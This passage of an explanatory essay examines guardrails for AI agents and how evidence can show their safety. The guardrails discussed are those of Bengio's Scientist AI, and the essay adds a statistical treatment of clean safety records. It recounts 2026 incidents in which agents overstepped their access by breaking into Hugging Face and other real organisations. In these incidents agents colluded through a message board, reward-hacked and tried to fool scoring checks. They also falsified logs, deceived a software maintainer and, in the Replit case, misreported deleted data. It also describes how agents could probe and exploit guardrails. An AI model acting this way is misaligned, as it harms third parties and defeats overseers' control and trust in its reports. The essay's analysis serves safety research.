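The supplier's 500 gate systems together make a million decisions a year, so they would take 1,000 years to make a billion. Ten million agents that each took 100 actions a day would take a billion actions in one day.

The June paper's filter has a similar problem, although it limits how much an answer raises the odds of harm compared with withholding it. Suppose the limit is 1%. If 1,000 answers each raise the odds by that much and the effects multiply, the odds grow about 21,000-fold (1.01^1,000), turning a one-in-a-million chance of harm into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable answers could add up in this way and suggest dividing a total allowance among them. To keep the odds from more than doubling over 1,000 answers, each answer could raise them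 by only about 0.07%.

The filter also relies on inaction being safe. Bengio and colleagues say that the right limit needs a separate analysis where withholding an answer carries its own risk. The dam is such a case, so a guardrail there would have to compare the harms of opening the gate with those of keeping it shut.

### Estimating rare harms

A limit of one in a million is useful only if the predictor can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. To be 95% confident from experience alone that an action causes harm less than once in a million times, an owner would need to see it done about three million times without harm. For one in 100 billion, she would need about 300 billion harmless trials.

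In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio makes the related point that safety tests give incomplete evidence, and he seeks mathematical limits on risk to supplement them. A predictor could also reason from theory, as engineers do about dams that have never failed, but its estimate would be only as good as the theory.

Several theories may fit the same data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a guardrail could check each action beforehand to limit the chance of harm, even when nobody knows which theory is right. Suppose there are ten theories. Under the correct one, the chance of harm is 50%, and under the other nine it is zero. The average is 5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 10% would allow the action.

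A more cautious guardrail would use the highest estimate of danger from any theory that is still plausible, and would block the action. Deciding what counts as plausible is difficult. A strict standard may exclude the correct theory before enough evidence for it has arrived. With a loose standard, almost any action will be dangerous under some theory, so the guardrail will block nearly everything.

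Bengio would also train the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the guardrail could reject an action when the answer about it was unreliable. If a person then decides, this is a form of deferral. It has the same weakness, because the predictor may be wrong about its own reliability.

An agent may also search for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly allows one harmful action in 10,000. It would work very well against an agent that proposes a harmful action by accident, but an agent that tries 10,000 different versions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a "completely adversarial case is hopeless", because no guardrail will ever be perfect. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent does not learn to exploit the cases where the guardrail is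 uncertain. Shutting an agent down after five blocked attempts would be simpler and would leave it about a 0.05% chance, unless it could practise on a copy of the guardrail first.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People act on forecasts, so a forecast can change the event it describes. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 10%, but a 90% chance if the forecast is higher, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 2% and 90% would both be accurate. A system that optimized only for accuracy could give either one, even though the bank would be much safer with the first.

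Bengio and colleagues express this with the equation

**q = P(Y | do(forecast = q))**

Here Y is the event, q is the published probability, and "do" is Pearl's operator, so the right-hand side is the chance of Y if somebody publishes q. In the bank example, the equation has two solutions. Bengio and colleagues would have separate code, with published and audited rules, choose between them, and it could pick the safer forecast. This seems better than letting the predictor choose, although whoever writes the rules is then making a decision about the bank.

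Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. Suppose people in the town below the dam will leave if they hear that the chance of a deadly flood is 10% or more. That chance is 30% if they stay and 1% if they leave. Any forecast of 10% or more is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low. Bengio and colleagues would publish the number that comes closest to being right, which here is 10%. Publishing both conditional forecasts, 30% if people stay and 1% if they leave, would be more honest and more useful.

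A system trained on the results of its own forecasts might learn to cause the events it predicted. LawZero would instead ask during training what would happen if the system gave one answer or another, without rewarding any real result. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

### Competing with agents

Even a perfect predictor would have to compete with agents that both predict and act. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a laboratory that stops its AI from exploring will always fall behind laboratories that allow it. The post also argues that no system can learn causes without acting, because passive records show only correlations.

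The second argument is too strong, because a system can learn from other people's experiments. Its training data could include thousands of medical trials in which researchers decided at random who got a drug. A reader of the post also pointed out that people's accounts of causes are usually right. The critic replied that a system limited to such material would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

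This is a fairer objection, because new science often needs new experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the data equally well, the Scientist AI would average their predictions without trying to find out which was correct. A person could still ask it which experiment would best distinguish the theories, and then run that experiment. This keeps a person in charge but is slower than letting an agent run a hundred experiments overnight.

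Bengio and colleagues answer the general objection by keeping the predictor neutral and putting any necessary searching and tool use in separate code that people can inspect. This could make a predictor more competitive, but it also makes the complete system more like an agent.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested that running an equally capable predictor as a monitor would roughly double the computing bill. Bengio agreed, but thought a guardrail might need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. He expects companies to want a system that is both safe and capable once somebody shows that it works. But the supplier of the gate systems had a financial reason to drop human review, and it might drop a guardrail for the same reason.

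### Misusing a neutral predictor

A predictor with no preferences would also have no preference against helping someone poison people. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the full system. In a public version, they would allow only questions about facts, not questions about how an expert would behave, such as "What would a skilled chemist do next?" A second copy of the predictor would block questions whose answers seemed likely to cause serious harm.

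These restrictions would stop the easiest misuse. But someone could split a request for a recipe into 50 factual questions, such as whether one substance reacts with another at 80 degrees. Each answer might add very little risk, as with the 1,000 answers that each raised the odds by 1%. The filter would need to track what a user had already asked, and even that would fail if several people divided the questions among themselves.

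The people who control the system are harder to restrict, because they can remove the filter. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize lasting power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. He thinks preventing such a takeover will take international agreements as well as safer systems.

### What researchers have built and tested

Most of the published work on the Scientist AI is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers had used related methods to find and weigh explanations in narrow fields, with neural networks much smaller than those in leading AI systems. Nobody had yet shown that the methods would work at a larger scale. One co-author described *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* as "basically maths plus some toy experiments", which assumed that a suitable predictor was already available.

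In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that they were testing each component at increasing scales, but they gave no results. The June paper lists requirements for the text-relabelling software but does not provide a finished version. It also leaves to future work tests of whether the predictor interprets questions as intended and avoids false confidence.

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could prove them wrong. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points, then search for dangerous ones among those that fit the data about equally well. Finding many would show that R is not small, but failing to find any would be weaker evidence that it is small, because the search might have missed them.

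Bengio told 80,000 Hours before the June paper came out that LawZero planned an early, "scrappy" version for use as a guardrail, and that the mathematics would probably not apply to it. Fine-tuning an existing language model would be a cheap way to start, but the June paper's design rules out starting from such a model, which has already learned to imitate people. The theorem may well not cover the first versions that anyone can test. Companies would still have a reason to use a scrappy predictor if it blocked more harmful actions than today's monitors and no more harmless ones.

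## What AI agents did without permission in 2026

Companies already run agents without a predictor like LawZero's to check them. In 2026 some of these agents broke into other people's computers, and the investigations that followed make it possible to ask where the fault lay in real cases. There are three main possibilities:

- The system misread its situation.
- The system read its situation correctly but pursued the wrong aim. This includes pursuing an assigned goal by means that the people in charge would forbid.
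- People gave the system access or instructions that they should not have given it.

At the dam, branches against the gauge could cause a misreading, and a badly chosen score could give the system the wrong goal. If an engineer connects a practice version of the software to the real gate, the fault is hers. One incident can involve all three problems, but better interpretation of data corrects only the misreading.

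Investigators judge what an agent "believed" mostly from the reasoning it wrote as it worked. This reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not fully explain the agent's behaviour.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

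OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity to measure what the models could do. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, though nobody intended this. OpenAI reported in August that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

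The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

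METR's investigators found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. At least one refused because it recognised the activity as malicious. Earlier reports had made the attack sound like a misreading. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and cited a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

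The agents had the wrong aim, but they also misread how their work would be checked. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. They held off submitting them because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would look at how they got the codes. OpenAI had not installed such a check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the supposed check worked.

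OpenAI puts more emphasis on a simpler motive, finding solutions to the tasks. The two motives overlapped. METR used software to sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The reasons included getting information about the scoring or access to it for 97 agents, and getting solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89. METR did not have time to check these results carefully.

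If the agents had correctly understood the scoring, they would probably have submitted the codes and not broken into Hugging Face. That would still have been cheating, and it would have inflated OpenAI's measure of a dangerous ability, with no break-in to prompt an investigation.

OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program that it was not supposed to see. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward for it. OpenAI found that similar cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. This is reward hacking, and better data about the outside world would not have corrected it, because the agent was right about what would earn the reward.

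The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, although OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

None of the agents asked a person whether to continue. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried. One noted that there was no user to notify. The third version of the reply, in which an unsure system stops and asks, works only if someone is available to answer. But most of these agents had no doubt about whether they had permission, so a help button might have changed little.

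### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of these runs.

Each agent's task was to find a piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The misreading began with false information from Anthropic, which had told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

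Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, had a fictional target with the same name as a real company's website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of company data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. In its reasoning, it had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A model whose training text stops before 2026 may assume the real year is earlier and find that date suspicious. If that happened here, it is an example of distribution shift. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One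 belonged to a security company, and the agent used passwords from it to get further into that company's systems.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the computer was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped. This is how interpretation is supposed to limit harm, but here it came only after the break-in.

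Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may be getting better at this, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also thinks the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That description is reasonable for the research model, and perhaps for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but also reports that it reasoned this way in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model seems to have known that it was attacking a real company and not treated this as a reason to stop.

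Mythos 5 wrongly believed it was in a simulation, and it also gave too little weight to what would happen if it was wrong. Even if its evidence had justified 95% confidence, publishing the package would still have carried a 1-in-20 chance of attacking strangers, in exchange for success on a test. An agent that cared enough about those strangers would have stopped.

### The AI Security Institute's test

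The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in its own work that same week. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs influenced one another, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Without that influence, Mythos 5 might not misbehave in a fifth of such tests.

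In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. This is the clearest success for human review in these incidents. The maintainer could examine the code before it took effect and had the authority to reject it, and rejecting it was safe. AISI still thought the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

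AISI could not determine when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world. The agent may have mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, or it may have known that the maintainer was real and been willing to deceive a real person to complete its task. Both possibilities are worrying, because even a system that deceives people when it thinks they are fictional will deceive a real person if it makes that mistake once.

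AISI's setup also contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid manipulating people, because it was unclear whether safety-trained models needed such an instruction. As in Huang and colleagues' experiments with missing limits, the agents could pursue the task without asking about an unstated rule.

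### Two accidents in ordinary use

These incidents all happened during tests. Two accidents from July 2025 show how agents can also cause harm when ordinary customers use them.

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. He reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to make any changes. It also told him he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate the databases agents use for development from customers' live ones.

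The agent later said it had panicked when it saw empty results. A language model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, so it is unclear whether the agent misread the database. But it broke a clear instruction, and Replit's setup let it delete data it had no need to touch.

In the other case, a user named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder apparently failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and the files it moved overwrote one another. The agent was trying to do what Gupta asked and needed access to the files to do it. But it misread the state of the computer, and checking that the folder existed would have prevented the loss.

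### Who noticed and how long it took

| Incident | Earliest unauthorised access or action | Who noticed first | When the organisation running the agents found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 20 July |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April 2026 | Anthropic | 24 July |
| AISI's test | 25 July 2026 | AISI | 28 July |

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

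The service crashed on 4 July, and staff then found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of handling incidents had not understood the importance of the agents' messages to one another.

OpenAI's staff read the warning, unlike staff at Knight Capital, who generally did not read the emails that could have warned them. OpenAI's staff also had the authority to stop the tests, and eleven days to do so between the first alert and the agents' new escape. But they misjudged what the warning meant, so human interpretation of the data did not prevent the harm.

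The agents gained administrator-level control across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they first ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack nine days later, after Hugging Face had shut them out.

Anthropic found its incidents within two days of starting to look, although records of the earliest had existed since April. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of an alert from general security monitoring, but by the time of the alert agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. Monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran might have caught them sooner.

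Agents can also damage the evidence that reviewers need. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained false records of some of the agent's actions. These were small experiments, apparently intended to fool the automatic scoring rather than people. METR could not rule out subtler changes.

The investigators also had far too much to read in their six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. In one case, such an agent failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked what they could, but they had to rely on some summaries without reading the transcripts behind them.

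After discovering the incidents, the organisations paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the incidents also led to a temporary halt in AI training. These pauses were human interventions to prevent further harm, but they came too late to stop the break-ins.

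### What a correct reading would have prevented

One way to separate misreading from wrong aims is to ask whether each agent would still have acted without permission if it had understood its situation perfectly and nothing else had changed. The answers are judgements, because nobody has rerun the incidents.

| Incident | Would it still have happened? |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The cheating would, but probably not the break-in |
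| Opus 4.7 | Probably, since it continued after recognising a real company |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Probably not |
| Anthropic's research model | Probably not |
| AISI's test | Unknown |
| Replit | Unknown |
| Gemini CLI | No |

Better interpretation might therefore have prevented about half of these incidents. But the Hugging Face case suggests it could sometimes make matters worse. The agents wasted days on a check that did not exist. If they had had the same aim but understood their situation better, they would have cheated more efficiently, and in another setting they might have known which alarms to avoid.

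Restricting access helps against both misreading and wrong aims, because an agent cannot break into a company it cannot reach. In Anthropic's tests, disconnecting the agents from the internet would probably have been enough. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline, but they found previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them.

### How normal use differs

Users of these models normally have more protection than the testers did. After the attack, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the software and instructions used in its coding product made agents less than one-hundredth as likely to attack systems outside their task. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents.

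These results are encouraging, but the companies produced them and know what kind of failure they are looking for. A hundredfold reduction might also be too little when many agents share what they learn. With seven attackers instead of 700, one could still have found a way into Hugging Face and told the others. Developers will also keep running some tests without safeguards, because they need to know what a model can do if the safeguards fail.

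Outsiders can check the developers' accounts only to a limited extent. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and had the right to remove non-public information from its report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The agreed questions did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover this and whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour. Answers to both questions would help to distinguish a wrong aim from an unlucky combination of circumstances.

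None of these incidents was a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died, and the known damage was mostly stolen or lost data. The attack on Hugging Face probably did not come close to causing a catastrophe, because the agents were trying to pass a test and had little to gain from destroying anything.

The agents could have done more damage, however. One agent obtained a key that would have let it delete working machines at Hugging Face. It decided not to, citing "huge ethical risks", but kept using other stolen passwords. The agent's own restraint was protecting the machines. At a company that controls a dam or a power grid, the same level of access could put many lives at risk.

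## What evidence would settle the question for deployed systems

Researchers can test claims that specify one system, what it may do without approval, and the conditions it works in, but no experiment can show whether AI in general is too dangerous to act alone or whether interpreting data in general makes it safe. For example, the dam's owner might claim that version 4 of the gate system makes a dangerous error less than once in 100,000 decisions when it may open the gate halfway without approval and storms are no larger than any of the past 30 years. If the supplier releases version 5, or the owner lets the system open the gate fully, the claim needs new evidence.

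The fear and the four versions of the reply can all take this form:

- Fear: removing the engineer's approval would let more dangerous errors take effect.
- Understanding: the system fails so often in unfamiliar storms that no owner would give it the gate.
- Review: at their normal workload, engineers stop at least 90% of its dangerous errors.
- Deferral: the system asks a person before at least 90% of its dangerous errors.
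- Prediction without action: a predictor warns of floods in time, and no owner connects it to the gate.

### What a clean record proves

An owner who wants to defend a system will usually point to experience first, because it has run for years without a disaster. Suppose it has made n decisions, each with the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n:

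**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

If a system has made n decisions without a catastrophe, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p, the probability that a decision causes one. If p were higher, the chance that a catastrophe would already have happened would be at least 95%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death may still have a death rate of up to 3%.

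In the model of expected catastrophes (N × e × m × s), an unreviewed gate system had a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per decision. Showing that the rate is no higher than this would take three billion decisions without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years of operation at all 500 of the supplier's dams. Fifty years without a catastrophe would leave an upper bound of 0.06 a year across those dams, or about one every 17 years.

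A clean record is also nearly useless for comparing two arrangements. In the model, catastrophes came every 10,000 years with review and every 1,000 years without it. The chance of fifty clean years is 99.5% with review and 95.1% without it. An inspector who initially thought the dams were equally likely to have reviewers or not should be only 51% sure that they did after fifty clean years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made this argument about software long before anyone worried about AI agents. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours from the critical systems of an airliner. That is less extravagant than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer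 with no other information should conclude after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another t hours comes out as

**t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about one chance in a million of running another billion. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must already have run a billion hours without failure, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

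Engineers have other information, such as how carefully they built the system, but it is only of limited help. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the target is a million hours and the tests last a thousand, so the observer must largely believe that the system meets the target before testing begins. A good history with earlier products also adds only modest confidence. If a company's methods have succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about them, Littlewood and Strigini's formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives a 92% chance that the next product will succeed.

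### Updates, new conditions and shared faults

The count of clean decisions is reliable evidence only if the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. A cautious owner would therefore restart the count after every update, or at least discount the older decisions heavily.

Longer testing and repair brings diminishing gains, because engineers find the most frequent faults first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes'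 downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Moving a system to a new place causes the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another. For example, three billion decisions without a failure at dams in a dry country would be weak evidence of how the system would perform at a dam in a wet one.

When every copy shares the same software, n may also be much smaller than it looks. If the disaster people fear is a faulty update that reaches all 500 dams at once, each update is one trial, however many decisions follow it. Ten years of monthly updates without a disaster is 120 trials. The upper bound is then 3/120, or 2.5% per update, which is equivalent to about one disaster every three years. The ten million clean decisions made in that decade barely lower this figure.

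The owner can also design the dam so that no single piece of software needs such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear plants that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose the gate software fails once in 10,000 dangerous storms, and a separate float that lifts the gate also fails once in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million storms. The owner can check each part with about 30,000 trials without a failure, while checking the whole system directly would take 300 million. But if 1% of the software's failures have a cause that also jams the float, the two fail together about once in a million storms, a hundred times as often.

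### What Waymo's record shows

The largest public record of machines making potentially dangerous decisions without a person in control comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas up to June 2026. A car that meets a confusing situation can ask a remote worker for information, so the record includes some deferral to people, but no one approves each driving decision.

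In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that average. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a death rate similar to the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

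*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this calculation considers only a car's mileage. Nobody builds a driverless car without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives, and clean miles add to that confidence. The author still thinks strong claims are hard to prove and depend heavily on how confident one was before the car drove.

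Waymo has now driven enough miles to compare its rates of common harms with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 56.7 million miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types in the study was significantly more common than for human drivers. Over the longer distance to June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for average drivers in the same areas.

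An outside check found a smaller but still large benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these over about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher.

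Automatic emergency braking seems to explain only a small part of Waymo's reported safety advantage. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports some critics' objection that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average car and driver mostly shows that such braking works. By Waymo's figures, it prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these are about a quarter of all crashes. That would cut the total by about 12%, while Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes. The comparison also favors Waymo because the average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. An attentive driver might do much better than that average.

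Waymo's driving record is good evidence against the simple fear that removing people from a decision always makes it more dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the average death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with none would barely count as evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

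Waymo also pools data from different software versions. Its cars drive about 50 million miles in three months. Over that distance, average human drivers would have about ten crashes with serious injuries and perhaps 0.5 deaths. If Waymo replaced its software every three months, no single version could drive enough miles for its death rate to be measured.

The driving record provides almost no evidence about catastrophes. One car cannot kill thousands of people, so a catastrophe would require something like a faulty update or a cyberattack that made Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars dangerous at the same time. Ordinary driving does not test for that. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, and Waymo says that none of its cities gets much snow.

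### The same system with and without approval

Since waiting for catastrophes is hopeless, researchers have to measure the steps that lead to one. The most direct test of the fear is to run the same system with a person's approval and without it. The dam's owner could simulate 2,000 difficult nights, with real floods, jammed gauges and false alarms, and choose at random 1,000 on which an engineer must approve each move of the gate. Some invented results show how to read such a test:

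| Dangerous errors in 1,000 nights, acting alone | With approval | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | Keeping the engineers, because they stop most errors |
| 50 | 48 | The fear, because neither the machine nor the review is safe |
| 2 | 2 | Letting the system act alone in the conditions tested |
| 2 | 6 | Letting it act alone, if more trials confirm the result |

The top row supports both the fear and the second version of the reply, because it shows that review works and that removing it is dangerous. The result in the bottom row could easily be due to chance, so the owner would need several thousand more nights of data before drawing a conclusion. The owner should also count the good decisions that engineers delay or reject, since closing a gate late can flood people too.

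For agents that do office work, researchers can use real tasks that are easy to undo, such as reorganising files that have a backup. Car developers can get both halves of the comparison from one drive. Kalra and Paddock describe test cars with a trained operator who takes over when something seems about to go wrong. The developer then works out what the car would have done if the operator had not intervened. The weakness of this method is that the outcome without the intervention comes from the developer's own simulation.

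Waymo has also reconstructed, in simulation, fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about mistakes that people make, but it can't reveal a mistake that only the software would make, because no such crash was in the records.

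### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Approval rates, such as the 93% of requests that the coding agent's users approved, are weak evidence of whether reviewers are paying attention. Planted errors are a much better test. The dam's owner could slip 300 wrong recommendations into the engineers' normal work, with a block that keeps the gate from moving if they approve one. If they catch 270, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 93%. If they caught 27 out of 30, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 74% to 97%, which is too wide to be much use.

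The catch rate for dangerous errors is the one that matters. Suppose that 20 of the 300 planted errors could have broken the dam, and engineers caught 10 of those and 260 of the other 280. The overall catch rate is still 90%, but the rate for dangerous errors is about 50%, and with only 20 of them the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The owner should therefore plant far more dangerous errors than would occur naturally.

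The engineers see about 19 real errors a week across the 500 dams. If the supplier planted all 300 errors in one week, errors would become about 17 times as common and everyone would start looking for them. Spreading the 300 over a year would add less than a third to the usual number, so the result would better reflect ordinary working conditions.

Planted errors also include only the kinds that somebody thought of. To estimate how many real errors go unnoticed, the owner could have two engineers check the same decisions separately. Suppose one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second engineer found two-thirds of the first one's errors. If her 50 are also two-thirds of all the errors, there are 75 in total. Together the engineers found 70 different errors, so about five went unnoticed.

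This estimate is probably too low. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even when separate teams write programs, one program is more likely to fail on an input if another has failed on it, because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, an engineer is more likely to miss an error that another engineer has missed.

If engineers caught a high proportion of dangerous errors, both at a normal workload and late at night, that would support the second version of the reply. A catch rate of 50% would support the fear, unless something else stops the errors that engineers miss. Researchers can test deferral the same way, by giving a system misleading data and counting how often it refers the decision to a person before acting.

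### Correcting the reading and nothing else

Better interpretation of data limits the danger only to the extent that misinterpretation causes it. Researchers can measure how much it causes by improving the system's data, or its interpretation of the data, while leaving its aims and permissions unchanged.

In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had told its agents that they were in a simulation when some of their targets were real. Researchers could build a sealed copy of such a test and run it 400 times, telling the agents in half the runs that the companies are imaginary and in the other half that they are real. Suppose agents attack companies outside their task in 40 of the 200 runs where they are told the companies are imaginary. If they do so in only 2 of the other 200 runs, misreading was the main cause and the reply is right about this system. If the number is 15, misreading accounted for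 about five-eighths of the attacks. If it is 35, most of the attacks did not depend on the false belief.

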